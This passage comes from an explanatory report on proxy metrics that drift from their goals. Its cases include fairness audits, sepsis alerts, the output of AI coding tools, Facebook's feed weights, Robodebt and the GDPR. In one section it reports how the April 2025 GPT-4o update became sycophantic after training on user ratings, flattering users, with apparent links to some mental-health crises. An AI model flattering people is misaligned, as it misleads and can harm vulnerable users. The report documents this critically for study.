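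Passing the test is evidence against one specific failure. The auditor limits the chance of a false pass, usually to 5%, and uses a stricter threshold when testing several models or outcomes. An inconclusive result may mean that the model predicts the wrong thing, or only that the sample was too small. Coston recommends collecting more data first and, if the result persists, reconsidering the choice of target instead of adjusting the model until it passes.

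Coston trained a simple model on law school admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether students would have above-median grades in their first year. The model passed the test for gender, but the result for race was inconclusive. Race was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of students. A second version, trained to hide race, also gave an inconclusive result.

The race result should be interpreted cautiously because 93% of the students in the data were white. A model with no information about individual students can assign each one a 93% chance of being white, for an average log loss of about 0.25. For above-median grades, where the split is even, the best it can do is assign 50%, for a loss of 0.69. A useless score would therefore appear to predict race better than it predicts grades. Calibration doesn't remove this advantage, because the probabilities of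 93% and 50% are already calibrated.

A measure that doesn't depend on outcome frequencies still supports Coston's concern about the original model. The model scored a white student above a non-white student 89% of the time, but scored a student with above-median first-year grades above one without them only 63% of the time. The evidence against the second version is weaker. Its scores correlated less with race than with any of the three permissible outcomes, so it may have failed mostly because of the 93%.

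Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, on data from Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was arrest within two years, and the impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS passed neither comparison, though it narrowly missed on race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Even a pass would not have shown that the score predicts crime, since police arrest some groups more often than others for similar behaviour. Coston stresses this limit and uses arrest only to illustrate the method.

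The test also depends on choosing the right impermissible outcome. The health-cost model's main fault was that it predicted cost instead of illness. The fault was not mainly that it identified race, since its average scores for Black and White patients were close, at the 52nd and 50th percentiles. To detect the main fault, an auditor would have had to treat high cost as the impermissible outcome and compare it with a record of illness, which requires the same scarce medical data that Obermeyer and colleagues needed.

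### Sepsis warnings

Hospitals want early warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 evaluation by Wong and colleagues of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it produced alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

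In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 60 of whom develop sepsis, a model with these rates would alert staff to 180 patients. About 20 of those patients would have sepsis, and the model would miss the other 40 cases. Choosing 180 patients at random would find about 11 cases, so the model is better than chance, but staff would have to check nine patients for each case they found. They may start to ignore the alerts, which would reduce the benefit further.

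Sepsis is also hard to use as a label because, as with the billing codes in the stroke study, clinicians record a diagnosis only after they have begun to suspect it. Suppose a model's inputs include orders for antibiotics and blood tests, and its designers count a prediction as early if it comes before the recorded diagnosis. The model can then score well by detecting that a doctor has already started to act, which gives the doctor no new information. The figures from Wong and colleagues do not show how much this contributed to the Epic model's poor results.

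Liu and colleagues argue that hospitals and other institutions should judge such systems by their effects on people instead of by their accuracy. A comparison of patients before and after the introduction of another sepsis system indicated lower mortality afterward. Mortality is closer to the goal than any measure of accuracy, although other changes in care during the same period could have contributed to the decline.

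The evidence from education is stronger. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect. What happened after the prediction may explain the difference, since a warning helps only if someone can do something useful with it. In one pilot study, employment caseworkers largely ignored a tool's recommendations.

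### Code written and software used

Companies that adopt AI coding tools face the same choice of measure, because they want useful software but code is easier to count. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and measured several stages between writing code and releasing software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the current year may have been using AI privately.

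The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work without supervision.

| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | Whether the project needed them |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times | Whether the changes were good enough to keep |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times | Whether the proposals were worth accepting |
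| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | Whether the developer finished anything |
| Releases (versions packaged for use) | 1.3 times | Whether anyone used them |

A company that counted commits would report a gain of 180%, but one that counted releases would report 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what this implies. If $A$ is the amount of code and $H$ is human effort, output is

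$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Starting from $A = H = 1$, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more.

Demirer and colleagues then looked for signs that people used the extra software. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores but changed little on SourceForge, an older download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four. More of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

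The additional code may still have been valuable. Each release may contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would miss, and people need time to discover new apps. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could save many hours without being downloaded. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they could judge quality only indirectly. Still, the results show that growth in coding activity is a poor estimate of growth in the software that people use.

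### A target of twice as many pull requests

A company can also turn one of these counts into a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a business software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes accepted into its code) per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers over 28 months.

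The company approached its target in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, but developers' output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output because early adopters had already been much more productive than their colleagues. They consider this strong evidence that AI increased the number of pull requests, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt it.

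He and colleagues found that the additional pull requests were larger and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. This is the opposite of what Goodhart's law would suggest, which is that people would meet such a target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Additional working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

The downside appeared in code review, where another engineer checks a change before the company accepts it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviewers more often approved changes without comment. The company's metric did not account for how many changes a person had examined.

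The rates at which engineers reversed changes or fixed them afterwards stayed flat, which is some reassurance about quality. But these rates count only problems that someone notices, and engineers could notice fewer if they review code less carefully. He and colleagues had data on code, reviews and tool use, but not on whether customers got better software. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged experiments, so the researchers regard its gains as closer to an upper limit than an average.

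Data from public projects show a less consistent change in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. The share of pull requests that another person reviewed was typically about 8 percentage points lower when there was evidence of AI use. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted, so it may reflect a few very active contributors more than AI-written code in general.

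The choice of what to count can change the direction of the result. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) counted commits per project instead of per developer and found that the monthly average fell from 19.2 to 7.7 after a project adopted AI. In its main group of projects, however, the change in trend was not statistically significant. Developers may also spread their work over more projects, as they did in the study by Demirer and colleagues, so output per developer can rise while output per project falls.

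*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools across GitHub in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier, but cautions that such counts do not show how much more usable software people produced.

### Limits of the comparisons

The better outcome in each comparison is itself a proxy. Chronic conditions reflect health needs more closely than bills do, but a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the hospital's data made fewer outpatient visits than White patients despite being sicker, so they may have had more undiagnosed illness, and the true gap may have been larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues found. Measurements such as blood pressure reduce this problem but exist only for patients who have been examined. The study also relied on the programme's assumption that the sickest patients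 would benefit most. Testing that assumption would have required comparing similar patients with and without the extra care.

Few researchers get the access that these comparisons require. Obermeyer and colleagues had the model's inputs, scores and target variable, along with data on what later happened to the patients. Most outsiders have only some of these and have to guess why a system treats groups differently. He and colleagues obtained their data on condition that they not name the company, so other researchers cannot easily check the result against public information about its products.

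The studied systems are not a random sample, so researchers cannot use them to calculate how often deployed systems have a serious proxy gap. Researchers may choose systems that already look suspicious, which would make failures seem more common than they are. But they may also miss failures, because companies with something to hide have more reason to refuse access and many organisations never record the outcome that would reveal a problem.

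Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used health-risk models by how well they predicted costs. The same error could therefore affect many of these models, but its size in any one hospital would depend on how spending there differs between equally ill patients.

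## Case reports from companies and public inquiries

Internal memos, company post-mortems and evidence given to inquiries sometimes explain why people chose a metric, or why they kept it after learning of a problem, which is rarely clear from comparing a system's scores with real outcomes. These sources can also show what people wanted, what they knew and how a failure unfolded, but not how often metrics fail.

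### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the company would favour posts that started conversations, especially between friends and relatives. According to Axios' *Facebook chooses friends over publishers* (2018), Facebook would also measure success by engagement, such as comments, instead of time spent. Fortune (2018) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, as saying he was changing his product teams' goal from finding relevant content to encouraging meaningful interactions. He expected people to spend less time on the site, and cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people.

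The company called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, used internal documents to describe how it worked. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

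Facebook gave points for comments regardless of their content. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his company's posts, a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying". It drew 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives the value of a comment in January 2018 as 15 to 30 points, depending on its length. At those weights, the comments were worth as much as 240,000 to 480,000 likes, before any multiplier.

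Facebook also had a less publicised reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. In an internal training video, an employee cited both an "ethical duty" not to feed people too much video and the likelihood that they would abandon an app that was bad for them.

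The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. However, when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had gotten worse.

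Other warnings came from people who wrote posts for a living. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These accounts fit the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, but they are weaker evidence of how large the effect was. Parties have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own tone, and BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% after the change. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from company data, which showed that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

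They traced part of the problem to a component called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this component for posts about politics and health limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo on a meeting with Zuckerberg, he was open to testing the idea but said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

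That decision made MSI a guardrail metric for changes meant to correct MSI itself. Staff had presented evidence that the score rewarded the wrong interactions. Any correction would probably reduce those interactions and thus lower the score, so a rule against lowering it ruled out the corrections most likely to matter. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. One of its vice presidents said the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for such subjects.

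### The angry emoji

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on leaked documents, traced how the weight Facebook gave to emoji reactions changed over time. The history of that weight shows how slowly a correction can come even when it turns out to have no downside.

| Date | Value of an emoji reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 for every emoji |
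| 2018 | 4 for every emoji |
| 2020 | 1.5 for every emoji |
| September 2020 | 0 for "angry", 2 for "love" and "sad" |

In 2017, Facebook publicly described the weight it gave emoji reactions as "a little more than likes". Employees suspected early on that this weight would favour spam and clickbait. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed lower weights for some emojis that year, but managers dropped a plan to apply them worldwide at the last minute. One employee later attributed the decision to caution about treating some emotions as better than others. This was a real difficulty, because anger can also help spread a protest against a corrupt government.

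When Facebook finally cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and that their activity on the site did not change.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* and the Cato Institute both objected to the Post's account. They argue that engineers had to give new reactions some weight, and that a rarer, more emotional response is reasonable evidence of stronger interest. Anger was also the least used emoji, with 429 million clicks a week compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion for likes. If each emoji counted for five points, anger would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three sources. These arguments are a good answer to the claim that Facebook set out to promote rage, but they are less convincing about the weighting's effects. Angry reactions were concentrated on the worst posts,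 where they could determine what people saw even if they hardly affected the total.

Another fault, unrelated to emotion, was an engineering mistake that nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted. The company could demote a harmful post by halving its score. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that some reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

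### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the flattery and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The company's stated goal was a helpful assistant, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

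OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

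The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. None of the tests that could delay a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers who talked to the model before launch said it "felt" slightly off. Managers launched it anyway because of the good test results, a decision OpenAI has since called wrong.

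*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users of the new version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back each day. This return rate had become an important measure of success at the company. Among the results OpenAI examines in A/B tests, its post mentions "usage patterns" but not return rates specifically. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch, so the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

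Restoring an earlier version did not fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than older ones. The company promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good, which directly addresses the April decision. Its promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is less reassuring, because flattered users may stay satisfied. In randomised experiments, users trusted a sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

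The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot establish how much the chatbot contributed, and HH was in use too briefly to explain most of them. An average satisfaction score can miss such serious harm because it affects a small share of users. In a later sample, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. If an update made these users much worse off and everyone else slightly happier, the average would rise.

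### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for. It also said the company tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) went further, stating, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

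OpenAI's statement can be true while the company still works to increase use. Someone who opens ChatGPT for five minutes every day adds to the number of daily users without adding much time. In 2018, Facebook similarly accepted less time on the site in return for more interaction. Readers can't evaluate OpenAI's statement without knowing how much weight its managers give to return rates when those rates conflict with other evidence, and the company has not published that.

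In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. A team of psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though not at noticing harmful patterns across a long conversation. Some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

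The Information reports that OpenAI's leaders later told investors that growth had recovered, and attributed the recovery to two further updates that gave the model a warmer personality and made it better at work tasks. A warm assistant can still tell people they are wrong, so warmth isn't the same as sycophancy. But the company was again adjusting the model's personality partly for growth.

OpenAI also announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite protests from people who preferred it to the newer model. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o each day. The company gave up some loyal users, but too few to show what it would do if a safer model threatened its growth.

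### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used rule-based automation, not machine learning, to apply fixed arithmetic to two sets of government records. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and, according to Mortgage Business, raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,300.

The scheme's official aim was to recover welfare payments that people should not have received. It grew out of a broader effort to control the budget. According to the blog North Coast Voices, which summarises the royal commission's findings on the scheme, a minister proposed a government-wide debt recovery strategy in July 2014 that included data matching and private collection agencies.

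Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave the total an employer had paid over a longer period. According to a description reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), the department asked the person to explain if the two sets of records disagreed. If the person didn't reply, didn't explain the difference or accepted the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period, which was often the employment period the employer had reported. If the fortnightly average was higher than the income the person could have without losing benefit, the system treated the person as overpaid.

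Suppose a waitress earned $1,500 a fortnight for the first half of a year and claimed no benefits. She then lost her job, earned nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly received a $500 benefit in each. Under simplified rules, a claimant can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. Her employer correctly reports her total pay as $19,500 but mistakenly says she worked the whole year.

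| Per fortnight | While working | While claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,500 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $750 | $750 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | $175 |

The system calculates an overpayment of $325 for each of the 13 fortnights and bills her $4,225, although she owes nothing.

Suppose another waitress had the same job and pay, but secretly claimed the $500 while she was working and nothing afterwards. She was overpaid by the full $500 each time and owes $6,500. Averaging also puts her earnings at $750 a fortnight, so she gets the same $4,225 bill as the honest claimant, and both bills are wrong. The annual total is accurate, but the debt depends on when each person earned the money, which the total doesn't show.

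Robodebt therefore failed both conditions of integrity. The tax figures were not fit for calculating fortnightly income, and APRA (2024), an Australian financial regulator, notes in its overview of the inquiry that the method broke the income rules in the Social Security Act. Even complying fully with purpose limitation would not have made the calculation lawful. The measure was also wrong, because people did not necessarily owe the debts that the system raised. A government that judged the scheme by the value of debts raised would have counted the $4,225 debt raised against the honest waitress as a success.

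North Coast Voices quotes a passage from the inquiry about Stuart Robert, a minister responsible for the scheme in 2019. He told the commission of his "strong personal view" that averaging produced incorrect debts, but he had publicly defended the scheme by claiming that 99.2% of the debts were correct. He explained the figure in different ways, and in one interview linked it to the 80% of cases in which people could not explain a discrepancy. Failure to explain a discrepancy is poor evidence of a debt, because many people would struggle to prove what they earned in a particular fortnight several years earlier. Counting their debts as correct makes the scheme look more accurate.

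In 2020, the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister apologised. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Robodebt is the best documented of these cases because the commissioner could compel people to cooperate. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) counts over 958,000 government documents and 303 hours of hearings. By contrast, the accounts of Facebook depend on what one former employee chose to take, and much of what outsiders know about GPT-4o comes from OpenAI.

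### An ordinary project

Because all three failures were public scandals, readers may be inclined to look for a moment when somebody ignored the evidence. Passi and Barocas's study of CarCorp, a company that sold car dealers the details of people seeking loans, is a useful contrast because one of the researchers was in the office while the staff were still choosing their target variable.

CarCorp settled on a credit score above 500 as its proxy for a good lead, and stopped the project only when the models performed badly. The target moved away from the goal without a cover-up, as managers, analysts and data scientists negotiated each step around the data they had. Passi and Barocas found that such negotiations rarely included explicit discussion of ethics. If the models had predicted credit scores well, the project might have gone ahead without anyone asking again whether those scores identified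 good leads.

### Is the metric or the goal at fault?

Facebook and OpenAI both presented their problems as failures of measurement, and there are good reasons to accept this view. Facebook's engineers had to assign a numerical value to comments before they could know how publishers would respond, and the company eventually found a better weight for angry reactions that did not reduce activity. OpenAI's rules discouraged flattery, and it withdrew HH within days even though users had come back to that version more often. That is hard to explain if the company cared only about daily use. If this view is right, developers need broader tests, longer experiments and more respect for the judgement of people who have used the product.

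The opposing view is that the metrics matched the companies' goals. Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue in 2020 by selling users' attention to advertisers. OpenAI has written that "Adoption drives revenue", which pays for more computing power. If the real goal is revenue, a measure of engagement may track it closely, and a more accurate measure would only help the company pursue revenue in ways that harm its users. The same problem arose with financial aid in college admissions, described earlier, where the model worked well for the college but badly for poorer applicants.

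Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI when it began testing advertisements, made this argument in a New York Times essay republished by DT Next. OpenAI has promised that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it puts trust before revenue. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these principles but thought the company was creating strong incentives to override them later. She compared this with Facebook, which gradually abandoned early promises about privacy and letting users vote on its policies. Her comparison is a forecast, and her claim that OpenAI already optimises for daily users relies on other people's reporting. In May 2026, OpenAI said it planned to extend its advertising trial to five more countries, which will provide more evidence on whether the principles hold.

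The two explanations are easiest to tell apart when a fix would reduce engagement. The angry emoji case does not help distinguish them, because removing the emoji's weight did not reduce engagement, although Facebook did not know that in advance. Zuckerberg's response to Stepanov's proposal is more informative, because he had evidence that the metric promoted harmful posts and still made any broader correction depend on how it would affect that metric. He may have believed that MSI measured something good for users, but by 2020 his staff had given him reasons to doubt it. His response is the strongest evidence in these documents that better measurement alone would not have been enough.

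The evidence on OpenAI is more mixed. A missing test explains much of the April launch, and the company later released a model that was safer and less popular with some users. But when growth slowed, its managers set a target for daily use, which recreates the pressure that made HH look like the best candidate. The company's published statements cannot show whether it would now accept a lasting loss of users for a more honest assistant.

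Robodebt shows that the dispute extends beyond advertising and profit. A government that wanted to recover only genuine debts could have fixed the scheme by finding out what people earned in each fortnight, which was possible in principle from the start. If it mainly wanted budget savings, that correction would have looked like a loss, because it would have removed debts from the total.

Hitzig's preferred remedies therefore concern who has authority over the goal. One is a board of independent experts and users' representatives, with binding power over the use of conversations for advertising. Another is to charge businesses more to subsidise free access, which would reduce the need for advertisements. Both are aimed at the situation Stepanov faced, in which staff had already found the problem and needed someone with the power to act on it. They would not have caught the sycophancy in GPT-4o,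 for which OpenAI needed a better test.

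## Rules on data use and their enforcement record

Facebook, OpenAI and the Australian government were largely free to choose what they measured, but laws limit what organisations may do with personal data. Regulators can fine organisations that break these laws and in some cases order them to delete the models they trained. People still disagree about what makes a use of data appropriate.

### Consent and context

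Suppose a mental health clinic holds 200,000 messages between its patients and staff, and a software company offers to buy them. The company wants to train a sales assistant that notices when a customer is hesitant or upset and responds calmly, as the clinic's staff do with patients all day.

On one view, the reuse is appropriate if the patients consented to it. European law requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Patients who ticked a box about "improving our services" have not agreed to let their messages be used to sell phone contracts. The clinic could describe the sale clearly and include only the messages of patients who agree. But a patient waiting for an appointment may not feel free to refuse, and her consent doesn't cover other people she wrote about, such as a husband whose drinking she described.

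Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed a different account, contextual integrity. She argues that each social setting has its own norms about who may pass on what information, to whom and on what terms. A use of data is suspect if it breaks the norms of the setting the data came from. Her framework describes any flow of information by five features.

| Feature | Message to the clinic | Sale to the software company |
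|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient | The clinic |
| Recipient | A therapist | A software company |
| Subject | The patient and the people she mentions | The same people |
| Type of information | Symptoms, relationships, habits | The same, perhaps without names |
| Terms of transmission | In confidence, for treatment | For payment, for commercial use |

Selling what patients told a therapist changes the sender, the recipient and the terms on which the information was shared. Removing names would make the patients harder to recognise, but the sale would still break those terms, because the patients confided in the therapist to get treatment.

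*Technology as uncharted territory* (Mussgnug, 2025) cites Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit that counsels people by text message. It shared user data with a for-profit spin-off that made customer service software. The non-profit defended the arrangement by pointing out that it had removed identifying details and that users had accepted its terms of service. Many people still objected because they did not expect a crisis line to pass on conversations for that purpose. The non-profit ended the sharing within days of the first press report in 2022.

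In other cases, contextual integrity might allow a use that a strict consent account would forbid without new consent. For example, the clinic could train a tool on the same messages to find patients who need an urgent reply. The information would stay with the clinic and serve the patients' care. The weakness of Nissenbaum's account is that existing norms can be bad. She treats a broken norm as a reason for scrutiny and accepts a new practice if it serves the aims of the setting better than the old one, but people may disagree about those aims.

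Mussgnug extends the idea from privacy to measurement. Poverty researchers have developed norms for validating their measures and stating their limits. Developers who train models to estimate poverty from satellite images or phone records often skip both steps, and some of these models have underestimated extreme poverty. On this broader view, data moved to a new setting can lose both the permission for their use and their fitness for purpose.

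### Purpose limitation and minimisation

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Whichever ground an organisation chooses, it must also respect purpose limitation, which means it must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. When a new use rests on neither consent nor a specific law, the organisation must weigh five factors to decide whether that use is compatible with the original purposes.

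| Factor | Training the sales assistant | Training the clinic's urgency tool |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Almost none | Close, since both concern treatment |
| Context of collection | Patients expected confidentiality | Staff already read messages to see who needs help |
| Nature of the data | Health data, which have extra protection | The same |
| Consequences for people | Possible exposure, and no benefit to patients | Faster replies, or a missed emergency if the tool is wrong |
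| Safeguards | Removing names helps, but a story can identify someone | The data can stay inside the clinic |

No single factor is decisive, but the sales assistant does badly on nearly all of them. It would also need one of the narrow exceptions to the GDPR's general ban on using health data, such as explicit consent. The urgency tool has a much better case, but its likely consequences for patients depend on whether it finds the right ones. Whether the law permits this use of the data therefore depends partly on the quality of the measure.

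Data minimisation, a related principle, requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Inadequate data therefore breaches the principle, although organisations usually read it as an instruction to hold less data. The invented hospital's bills may be relevant to its patients' health but record illness too poorly to be used to decide who gets a nurse.

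Regulators have had trouble applying these principles to general-purpose models, whose developers can't list everything people will do with them. France's data protection authority accepts a description of the type of model and its main foreseeable functions. Its British counterpart treats developing a model and building an application on it as different purposes, so a developer can't use one vague statement for both. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, left the compatibility test out of the scope of its December 2024 opinion on AI models (Opinion 28/2024).

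The opinion mostly deals with "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* explains that an organisation must identify a lawful, real and precisely stated interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and show that people's rights do not override the interest. The Board accepted that AI developers can meet these conditions in principle, but did not make legitimate interest the default ground. It also asked authorities to consider the people whose data trained a model separately from those whose data the model handles in use.

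### A purpose for the model

The GDPR stops applying if a trained model no longer contains personal data. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier consider this a serious gap. Suppose psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings for research, and the researchers use them to train a model that detects signs of depression. The researchers could then delete every recording and sell the model to a company that screens job applicants. Applicants who never gave the researchers any data could lose work because of the model, even though the volunteers might suffer no harm.

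Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore propose purpose limitation for models. A developer would have to state a model's purpose before training it, and that purpose would also bind later owners. A regulator could then object to the sale to the screening company without showing that the model contained anyone's data.

The proposal would also help with measurement. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a model that predicted health costs. It would have suited an insurer planning its budget, but hospitals used it to decide who needed care. If its developers had been required to state a purpose, buyers and auditors could have compared that purpose with the actual use. However, a developer could state a purpose as broad as "supporting health care decisions", and it is hard to see how regulators would track a model that anyone can download and modify. The proposal suits specialised models much better than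 general-purpose ones.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU is moving towards looser rules for AI developers, but it has not yet changed the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of two proposals, one to amend the AI Act and one to amend the GDPR and other digital laws. Lawmakers adopted the AI Act proposal on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. On the GDPR proposal, the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, has agreed only its negotiating position, which it announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until the Parliament has its own position, and they had not begun by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data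 Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects the Parliament's position in February.

The most disputed change is the Commission's proposed Article 88c, which would recognise AI development and operation as a potential legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, developers would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests and give people an unconditional right to object. In May 2026 the Council's presidency moved the provision into a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation. IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that a recital didn't give businesses enough certainty. On 3 September the presidency returned the provision to the main text as Article 88 bis.

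noyb's *AI*, a statement by the privacy group that Max Schrems founded, calls the Council's version a "digital expropriation" and claims that it would make AI-related uses of personal data automatically lawful. This seems too strong. European Law Blog notes that the draft leaves the three-part test for legitimate interest in place. TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI* reports that, under the approved text, developing or operating an AI system is not by itself a legitimate interest. Purpose limitation would also remain, so a company with 20 years of private chats would still have to show that training a model was compatible with the reason it collected them.

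noyb is on firmer ground about the safeguards. The Council replaced the unconditional right to object with the ordinary one, which requires a person to give reasons relating to their own situation and lets the company continue if it has compelling grounds. European Law Blog raises a further concern. If lawmakers approve the interest in AI in advance, organisations may become less careful about defining what they want and whether they need the data to get it. "AI" covers everything from cancer detection to sales scripts, so approval of the whole category would reveal little about any one project.

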